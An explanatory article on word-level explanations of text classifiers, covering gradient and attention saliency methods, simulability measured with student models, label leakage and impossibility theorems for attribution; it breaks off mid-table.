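# Gradient-based and attention explanations of text classifiers: which help a student model predict the classifier, and how the amount of training data matters

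## What is a word-level explanation of a text classifier, and what is simulability?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a text received a particular label. Researchers have therefore built methods that score each word of the input by how much it mattered to the output. Some of these methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Others use attention weights, which many networks already compute when they combine information from different words.

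The methods often select different words. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compared the top-scoring tenth of words in film reviews under several methods. A common gradient method shared 30 percent of its picks with attention and 27 percent with another gradient method, where 10 percent would be expected by chance. They proposed judging explanations by how well they help a second model, the student, learn to predict the original classifier, the teacher. The student trains on the teacher's outputs together with the explanations, and is then tested on how well it predicts the teacher on new texts. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) later ran a similar comparison in *Learning to Scaffold*, and both studies ranked attention above gradients on film reviews.

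### From a review to a saliency map

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made up this review in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

A classifier first splits the review into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of rarer words. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers that represents the token inside the network. Layers of arithmetic turn these lists into one output score per category, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "negative" and −0.3 for "positive". The classifier predicts the label with the larger logit, here "negative", and a formula called the softmax converts the two logits into probabilities of about 82 and 18 percent.

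That label is wrong, since the reviewer liked the film and wanted more of it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's story, the error comes from the word "Iran", which is strongly correlated with negative sentiment. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" flips the predicted label to positive.

A saliency map is a list of importance scores, one for each token. Fernandes and colleagues define it as a distribution, so that the scores are never negative and add up to one, though some gradient methods produce negative scores before any such rescaling. Here are two possible maps for the review, with invented numbers:

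| Word | "Iran" map | "Disappointed" map |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| history | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Iran | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| only | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| disappointed | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| short | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| the seven other words together | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A gradient score measures how much the output would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed very slightly. An attention score comes from the weights the network uses to mix information from each token into its representation of the others. Experimenters often keep only the few highest-scoring tokens and discard the scores, which would reduce these two maps to a highlighted "Iran" and a highlighted "disappointed".

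### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulability

Which explanation is better depends on its purpose. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two criteria that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and experimenters usually measure it by comparing the highlighted words with words that people highlighted.

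The "Iran" map is faithful because that word produced the label, but few people would accept it as a reason to call the review negative. The "disappointed" map gives a reason people would accept, but it is unfaithful because that word did not produce the label. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote the example for a two-part system in which one component selects words and the other classifies from those words alone. If the first component has learned to imitate human highlights, it can predict "negative" from "Iran" but send "disappointed" to the second component. An ordinary classifier with a separate explanation method can have the same mismatch.

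This matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Their other example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows the model's real reasoning. They also argue that people cannot assess a map's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the map.

A third criterion is simulability (often spelled "simulatability"), which is how well a person or another model can predict the classifier's outputs on new inputs. A student that has seen several negative reviews with "Iran" highlighted might predict the teacher's mistake on a review of another documentary about Tehran. Highlighting "disappointed" would teach the student little beyond what it could learn from the labels.

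A faithful explanation may do little to improve simulability. If one review in a thousand mentions Iran, a student that learns this quirk gains at most a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy. An unfaithful explanation can also make the teacher easy to predict. For example, a method could highlight the first word of a review whenever the teacher's label is positive and the second word whenever it is negative. On the Iran review it would highlight "movie", which had nothing to do with the label and would convince nobody, but anyone who knows the rule could infer the label from the highlighted word's position.

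The meaning of "simulability" has changed over time. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for a property of a whole model: a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs can fail this standard while a small neural network passes, and a saliency map doesn't affect whether a model meets it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into a test of explanations. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". They also described counterfactual simulation, where people must say what change to the input would produce a different output. The task in a later variant is to predict the model's output on an edited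 input, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to explanations of large language models.

How simulability relates to faithfulness is unsettled. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the view that simulability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as a shift from internal faithfulness to usefulness. The first-word, second-word rule better supports the second view, at least for tests in which the predictor sees the explanation along with the input.

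### Simulation accuracy

When the student is a model, the usual measure is simulation accuracy, the share of unseen inputs on which student and teacher give the same label. Fernandes and colleagues write it as

$$\text{SIM}(S,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{1}\{S(x)=T(x)\}\big]$$

where S(x) is the student's label for text x, T(x) is the teacher's, and the bracketed indicator equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ. The 𝔼 stands for the average over texts that the student did not train on. Pruthi and colleagues use the same formula under another name.

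Take ten unseen reviews, five favourable and five unfavourable, with the Iran review as number 5:

| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Teacher | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | + |
| Student | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | + |

The student and teacher differ only on review 4, so simulation accuracy is 9/10. This score doesn't depend on the true labels. The student's negative prediction for the Iran review counts as correct because the teacher also predicted negative. Measured against the true labels, the student is right on only seven of the ten reviews.

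A reader who judges every review's sentiment correctly but knows nothing about the teacher would match the teacher on eight reviews out of ten, because the teacher is right on those eight. This score rises with the teacher's accuracy. The film-review teacher of Pruthi and colleagues was right 93.5 percent of the time, so the same reader would match it equally often. Explanations could then raise the score mainly by helping the reader predict the teacher's mistakes.

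One way to deal with this is to fill half the test with the teacher's mistakes, so that knowing the true label doesn't help. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in their tests with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, as did Pruthi and colleagues in a small study with crowdworkers. The other way is to compare the student with a baseline student that has the same architecture and trains on the same texts and teacher labels, but without explanations. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two students' simulation accuracies. The student experiments on film reviews use this baseline, so their argument depends heavily on gains of one or two percentage points.

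### Explanations that give the answer away

The baseline does not correct for the first-word, second-word rule if the student also receives explanations during the test. A student with the map can ignore the review, check which word is highlighted and score 100 percent. Researchers call this label leakage. Hase and Bansal point out that it makes forward simulation in its original form trivial for many methods. For example, LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one input, gives a predicted probability with its explanation.

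Such a code can arise without anyone intending it. Jacovi and Goldberg use the name "Trojan explanations" for highlights that encode the label in ways a reader would not expect, such as through their position or the punctuation they include. They tested existing two-part systems by training a separate network on only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, this network recovered one system's labels 69 percent of the time and another's 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They note that the systems themselves may not use that signal. A student in a simulation test still could. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built fake explanations from the classifier's predicted labels alone, and these explanations scored well on a benchmark designed to catch this kind of encoding.

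A subtler leak affects gradient methods directly. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) studies methods that compute scores for one chosen category, including integrated gradients. Words that count against the category get low scores and drop out of the highlight. For example, if a hospital note reads "pt denies chest pain" and "denies" is dropped, a patient with a 55 percent chance of readmission might appear to have an 80 percent chance. The paper proves that scores computed for the predicted category cannot, on average, leak the true label, but can make the predicted category look likelier than it is. That is the milder problem for most purposes, but in a simulation test the predicted category is the answer. A student that receives "disappointed" and "short" without "Interesting" does not see the part of the Iran review that makes it hard.

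Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, accepted test-time explanations and tried to limit the damage. In their design an explainer picks a few words from the text, and a "layperson", either a person or a simple linear model, must recover the classifier's label from those words. The layperson never receives the full review. Their communication success rate is the share of texts on which this works:

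$$\text{CSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,C(x_n)=L(E(x_n,C(x_n)))\,\big]$$

Here C is the classifier, E the explainer and L the layperson. The weakness is that E receives the label C(xₙ) and could simply pass it on to L. Pruthi and colleagues state that a first-words, next-words code would get a perfect score here. That seems overstated, because the message is an unordered collection of words and so doesn't preserve their positions. But a code based on the words themselves would work, such as a full stop for positive and a comma for negative.

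To guard against this danger, Treviso and Martins kept the layperson simple. When they trained an explainer and a layperson together, they also banned words like "the" and "of" and hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time. One of their results suggests that these precautions were not always enough. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the jointly trained pair reached 93.5 percent with under three words per message, while people who received the same words reached 58 percent. The problem does not appear on every task, since people did almost as well as the machine on film reviews.

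Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for leakage when scoring explanations. They worked with explanations written as sentences, which tend to leak the label. From a human explanation alone, their simulator guessed the label correctly about 85 percent of the time on one dataset and 97 percent on another. They test the simulator on each example with the input alone, the explanation alone, and both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the label right from the explanation alone. They compute the average gain from adding the explanation to the input separately for leaking and non-leaking examples, then take the unweighted average of the two gains.

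The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the simulator reached 92.3 percent accuracy with one set of machine-written explanations and 90.1 percent with human ones. After adjustment, the machine-written set scored −1.3 points and the human set +14.7. The adjustment's weakness is that it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight. If 999 of 1,000 explanations leak, the remaining one determines half the score, and if all of them leak, the score is undefined, as Pruthi and colleagues object.

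The alternative is to withhold explanations from the test. Hase and Bansal did this with people. Participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new ones, then studied the same 16 with explanations added and predicted again. Pruthi and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues use student models, which receive explanations only for their training texts and must label each test review from its words. An explanation that only encodes the label then barely helps, because every training text already comes with its label. Pruthi and colleagues included such a code as a control, and students did worse with it than with no explanation in 11 of 14 combinations of student, training method and amount of data.

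*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still supplies explanations for unseen inputs, so its scores and those from the withheld design measure different things, though both are called simulatability. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that withholding explanations leaves a loophole, because an "explanation" that listed all the teacher's parameters would let a student copy the teacher exactly. They close it by allowing only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by including students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

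## How do the three gradient methods score words?

The three gradient methods can give the same word very different scores, even when the classifier is the same. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows this for BERT, a pretrained language model, with a sentence from a film review. The name "eastwood" gets the highest score under gradient L2, the lowest under gradient × input, and one in between under integrated gradients. Such disagreements are common. When Pruthi and colleagues compared the top-scoring words from each method, integrated gradients shared 22 percent of its top words with gradient L2 and 16 percent with gradient × input.

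All three methods start by computing the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the output to explain, such as the logit for "negative", and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, giving the rate at which the output changes as that number increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for every token in one pass. An embedding of 768 numbers yields 768 derivatives, which each method has to turn into one score for the token.

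### Gradient L2 and gradient × input

Gradient scores came to text from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and they kept the largest absolute value as the pixel's score.

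Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to sentences. They plotted the absolute value of every derivative as a heatmap, with a row for each word and a column for each of 60 embedding dimensions. Gradient L2 reduces each row to one number by taking the length of the gradient vector:

$$s_i=\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x)\rVert_2$$

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, credit this score to Simonyan and Li. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trace the use of the L2 norm to two other papers from 2016. The score is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against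 the label.

Gradient × input comes from Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, who were picking the most telling sentences out of film reviews. They wanted a derivative for the word itself and not for the numbers in its embedding. A network can represent a word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying that list by the embedding table picks out the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

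$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

Gradient × input estimates how far the output would fall if a word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the gradient stayed constant on the way. Denil and colleagues used the absolute value. Later work often keeps the sign, which shows whether a word supports the label (positive) or opposes it (negative). If the student model needs a probability distribution, the signed scores must be converted first. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) show one review scored by several methods. Of the gradient methods shown, only gradient × input gives any word a negative score.

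Two invented words with two-number embeddings show how far the scores can diverge:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient L2 | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1.4 | −2 |

The output is very sensitive to the second number in word A's embedding, but that number is 0. Shrinking the embedding leaves that number at 0, so the output doesn't change, and gradient × input is 0. Replacing A with a word whose second number is large might change the output a lot, and gradient L2 reflects that possibility. An experimenter who keeps only the top word would choose A under gradient L2. Under gradient × input, they would choose A if the ranking keeps the sign and B if it uses absolute values, a detail that is easy to overlook.

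Pruthi and colleagues differentiate the log-probability of the predicted label, while Zhou and Shah differentiate the logit. For a two-category classifier with a single logit $z$ and probability $p$, this choice doesn't change either ranking. The chain rule gives $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla z$, so every token's gradient shrinks by the same factor. With two logits, as in the Iran review, the probability depends on the difference between them, so a ranking from one logit alone can differ from a ranking from the probability.

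BERT splits some words into several tokens, so the tokens' scores must be combined to score the word. "Unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able", each with its own embedding and score. The simplest method is to add the scores. This suits gradient × input, because the sum estimates how the classifier's output would change if the embeddings of all the pieces shrank to zero together. Adding is harder to defend for gradient L2, because it favours words that split into many pieces. If two pieces have gradients of length 3 and 4, their scores add up to 7, but joining the two gradients into one vector gives a length of 5.

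### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose a review contains two words of praise with strengths $a$ and $b$, and the classifier's score is $\min(1, a + b)$. With $a = b = 1$, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. A small change to either strength leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0. Both methods above therefore give each word a score of 0, even though these two words are the only reason for the high score. Researchers call this problem saturation. Deleting one word at a time doesn't solve it, because the other word keeps the score at 1.

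Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to solve it. Their method needs a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It follows the straight line from the reference to the real input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$s_i=(x_i-x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

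Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. The dot product again sums over the embedding dimensions, so each token gets one number.

For the two words of praise, the reference is a = b = 0. At point α on the line, both words have strength α, and the score is min(1, 2α). Each word's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the difference between the word's strength and its reference, 1 − 0, gives each word 0.5.

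These scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rose between the reference (0) and the review (1). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

$$\sum_i s_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line from the reference to the input, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all tokens, of each token's gradient times its difference from the reference. Adding up those changes along the whole line gives the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as giving meaning to a score's size and sign, since each score is a share of a known total. Completeness also justifies adding up the scores of a word's pieces, because the total stays the same however the pieces are grouped.

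Other paths satisfy completeness too. If the path first raises $a$ to 1 and then raises $b$, the first word gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0, and the opposite order reverses the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. For the function $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, however, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $a$, while averaging over both orders gives each input half, and they call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

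### The number of steps and the choice of reference

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points and averages the results. With five evenly spaced points for the two words of praise (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), only the first two fall where the score is still rising, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues use completeness as a check, and advise adding points until the sum roughly matches the change in output. They usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5 percent, but 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Pruthi and colleagues used 50 points, which requires 50 gradient calculations per review, compared with one for the simpler methods.

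The choice between logit and probability also matters for integrated gradients. The factor p(1 − p) changes along the line, so the two versions weight parts of it differently and can rank the words differently. Bastings and colleagues found that this choice affected integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

The reference is a bigger problem. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture, which is a valid input and shows nothing. For text, they used an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no real word. The embedding table is a finite list of learned vectors, one per token, and training is unlikely to set any of them to exactly zero, so the classifier is being run on an input unlike any it was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero embedding is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant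 words short embeddings, so a zero embedding stands for a word with no importance at all.

They also recommend a reference whose output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output. A two-category classifier may not have such a reference. The classifier from the first section gave the Iran review an 82 percent probability of being negative. If it gives the reference a 70 percent probability, the word scores for "negative" add up to 0.12. If it gives the reference 90 percent, they add up to −0.08, and the review's words appear on balance to oppose the label the classifier chose. Both sets of scores are complete, but they compare the review with different references.

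The reference can also be a real token, such as the padding token that fills up short texts, the token for unknown words, or the mask token that hides words during BERT's pretraining. Bastings and colleagues compared several references by planting artificial tokens that fully determined the label. In long film reviews with one planted token, integrated gradients on BERT's logits ranked that token first 59 percent of the time with the zero reference, 99 percent with the mask and 28 percent with padding. With the zero reference, the results matched those of gradient × input to two decimal places on all nine test sets, so the extra calculations didn't improve them. Raising the number of points from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most settings. A description of an experiment with integrated gradients is therefore incomplete if it doesn't name the reference.

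### Noisy gradients

A gradient describes how the output changes at a single point, and a highly curved function may behave quite differently a short distance away. Li and colleagues' simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. But the gradient scores were high for the second clause and low for "I hate the movie". The network confidently labelled the second clause positive when it was tested alone, so it must have relied on the first clause despite its low scores. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough for highly nonlinear cases.

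To reduce noise in the gradients, SmoothGrad makes small random changes to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) treats it as an improved form of the plain gradient. Integrated gradients also averages gradients, but along a line that leads far from the input. The amount of noise may depend on the network. Bastings and colleagues found that gradient L2 located planted tokens far better in BERT than in LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. They suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test that explanation separately.

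### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) criticize completeness, which looks like the strongest point of integrated gradients. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature varies slightly around its actual value while the others stay fixed. A feature is a single input number, such as an applicant's income.

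Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over the possible orders of adding the features. The theorem also assumes that the reference lies at least partly outside the small range of interest, and that the class of possible models includes functions made of straight segments, which neural networks can represent.

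Under these conditions, pick any two ways in which the output might respond to the feature nearby, and any score. There is a model that responds in the first way and a model that responds in the second, and both receive that score. Suppose the user adopts some rule for telling the two responses apart from the scores. The theorem bounds the rule's worst-case performance:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

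Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin flip already reaches this bound.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the reference be 0 and the actual value be 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| min(3x, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
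| min(x, 1 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first two models have the same score, but increasing x slightly raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The third model has a score of 0 although its output depends on x. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the whole path from the reference to the input, while the user asked only how the output responds to small changes at the input.

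The theorem therefore rules out two common inferences for a user who knows only the scores. The user cannot infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, which matters to a loan applicant deciding whether to raise or lower a number on the form. The user also cannot infer from a score of zero that small changes to the feature would leave the output unchanged, which matters to a hospital checking whether its model relies on a watermark in its X-rays.

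The scores still correctly account for the total change, since they satisfy completeness for all three models in the table. The theorem also does not apply to gradient L2 or gradient × input, since neither is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. In the saturation example, where the two words of praise both have strength 1, a slight change to either has no effect, so the gradient's score of 0 is correct for slight changes and a score of 0.5 would be misleading. Integrated gradients better explains where the model's score came from.

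Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the bad models in the worst-case theorem are not rare. They prove that, for a family of very simple one-feature functions with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

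None of these experiments used text. The proofs assume inputs that vary continuously, though the paper notes that the argument extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A student's simulation accuracy, by contrast, is measured on a single teacher and averaged over many texts. A proof that one score cannot identify a model's local behaviour in the worst case therefore does not settle whether thousands of highlights help a student.

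For users who do have a local question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. This always works in principle but can take many runs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which the model is sensitive, without false alarms. A question about one word can take a single run, such as replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" and checking the label.

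Later theorems reach similar conclusions in other ways. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each feature one score fails even for extremely simple functions if the features are correlated, and it proposes scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here is a requirement on the ranking, not on a sum of scores. The proof relies on the existence of different models that perform equally well, so the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn which features matter in the world, but less serious for a student that has to imitate a single fixed teacher.

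### Paths designed for text

A straight line from zero to the embedding of "disappointed" may pass through points that match no word, so the network computes gradients for inputs it never learned to handle. This problem doesn't arise with images, where the point halfway between a black picture and a photograph is a darker photograph. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the line with a bent path whose points stay close to the embeddings of real words. Each number in the embedding must still move steadily from its reference value towards its final value. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, choose the points differently. On sentiment classification and question answering, their version beat existing methods on most of the three measures used, which track how the prediction changes when high-scoring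 words are removed or are the only words kept.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises a different objection. Changing all the words at once can produce a sentence with another meaning, even if every point lies near a real word. The sequential method therefore moves each word in turn along a straight line from the mask token to its true value, while keeping all the other words at their true values.

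This repair moves only one word at a time, so completeness requires that word's score, summed over its embedding dimensions, to equal the whole change in output between the masked sentence and the real one. Apart from approximation error and any later rescaling, the sequential method therefore ranks words the same way as masking each word in turn and recording how far the output falls, which needs no gradients. The repair also brings saturation back. In the review with two words of praise, masking either one leaves the output at 1, so both words get a score of 0 again.

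## How do attention weights become an explanation, and what can they show?

A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, computes attention weights every time it processes a text. An attention explanation turns these weights into importance scores, one for each token. The film-review teacher in Fernandes and colleagues' study has 12 layers with four attention heads each, and every head computes a weight for each pair of positions in the text. A 200-token review therefore produces 48 × 200 × 200 weights, or about 1.9 million, which the experimenter must reduce to 200 scores.

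### Inside one attention head

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text and updates all of them in every layer. A head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determine how much position $i$ takes from position $j$:

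$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_u \exp(q_i\cdot k_u/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The scaled dot product inside the exponential is the attention logit, and the formula is the same softmax that turns a classifier's output logits into probabilities. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights from one query position add up to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if the total weight on the others falls.

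The head then averages the values using these weights, $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$, and passes the result on. The effect of $v_j$ on this average depends on both its weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and $v_j$ itself.

### From many heads to one map

Each query position has its own set of weights, so the experimenter has to pick one position or combine the weights from several. Transformer classifiers usually predict the label from the vector at a classification token, an artificial token added at the start of the text. Lopardo and colleagues use only the weights from that position. Fernandes and colleagues average the weights over all query positions, which measures how much attention a token receives from the whole text, including from positions that may matter little for the label.

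The heads often focus on different tokens, so their weights must also be combined. Experimenters can average the weights over heads or take each token's largest weight in any head. They can also use only the head that best matches human highlights, but this requires highlighted texts and favours plausible maps.

Averaging can happen before or after the softmax. Suppose one head has logits (2, 0, 0) for three tokens and another has (0, 0, 2):

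| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of head 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Weights of head 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Average of the weights | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Softmax of the average logits (1, 0, 1) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Largest weight in either head | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Averaging the logits first gives a flatter map than averaging the weights. The difference is small for two heads but can be large for 48. Suppose one head gives a single token in a 200-token review a logit of 10, and all other logits in all heads are 0. Averaging the weights gives that token about five times the score of any other. Averaging the logits first gives it only 1.23 times as much, because its average logit is 10/48, or 0.21. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the heads' weights and rescaling, so a high weight in one head has little effect unless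 other heads also give the token a high weight.

Fernandes and colleagues average the logits first. For token $j$ and head $h$, they compute the average logit over all $L$ query positions, then combine the heads and apply the softmax:

$$s_j^h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L} q_i^h\cdot k_j^h,\qquad e=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h\lambda_h s^h\Big)$$

The "all layers" explanation gives each of the 48 heads the same coefficient, $\lambda_h=1/48$. The "last layer" explanation gives each of the four heads in the final layer a coefficient of 1/4 and the other 44 heads a coefficient of zero. Another version learns the coefficients from how well students perform.

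### What a weight deep in the network refers to

In the first layer, an attention weight on position 7 applies to the embedding of token 7. After that layer, the vector at position 7 contains information from other tokens, and each later layer mixes in more. A large weight in the last layer may therefore fall on one word's position because of information that came from another word.

For example, a two-layer classifier might read a text with the words "not" and "good". In the first layer, the position of "good" draws 70 percent of its new vector from "not" and 30 percent from "good", while the position of "not" draws only on itself. In the second layer, the classification token gives the "good" position a weight of 0.9 and the "not" position a weight of 0.1. A map of the last layer's weights therefore ranks "good" far above "not". Tracing the contents of each position back to the original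 words instead gives "not" a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 and "good" a score of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, does this calculation for every layer by multiplying the attention matrices together. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used it for this reason in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, and noted that it assumes the attention weights alone determine how token identities combine. The result also depends on how rollout treats residual connections, which carry over the old vector at each position. Rollout usually counts that vector as half of the mixture. In the example, the position of "good" would then hold 65 percent "good", and the final scores would be 0.585 for "good" and 0.415 for "not", which reverses the order again.

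Norm-based analysis, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020, multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector it applies to. A token with a large weight but a value vector close to zero then gets a low score. This better measures how much each position contributes to one layer's output, but it does not by itself trace a position in a deep layer back to the input words.

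### Agreement with gradients

The dispute over whether attention explains predictions began with simpler networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. Such a network gives one weight per word, so it needs no pooling. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance. They measured importance by the absolute value of gradient × input, with the attention weights held fixed, and by the change in output after deleting each word.

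They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of words in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and deletion. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. In classifying messages about hockey and baseball, the τ between attention and gradients was only about 0.1.

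The LSTM mixes information between words, which seems to explain much of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the rank correlation (τ) between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

A long review contains many unimportant words, and their essentially random ranking could also lower τ. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should equally affect the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was higher by about 0.25 on average. They concede that attention and gradients might still agree on the few highest-scoring words, which is the agreement an experimenter needs when keeping only those words.

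Neely and colleagues reject agreement with other methods as a test of attention. They repeated the comparison with newer methods, on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DeepLIFT, one of the added methods, compares the network's internal activations with those on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two approximations of SHAP. These are some of their average τ values on film reviews, with raw attention weights for the LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT:

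| Pair of methods | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
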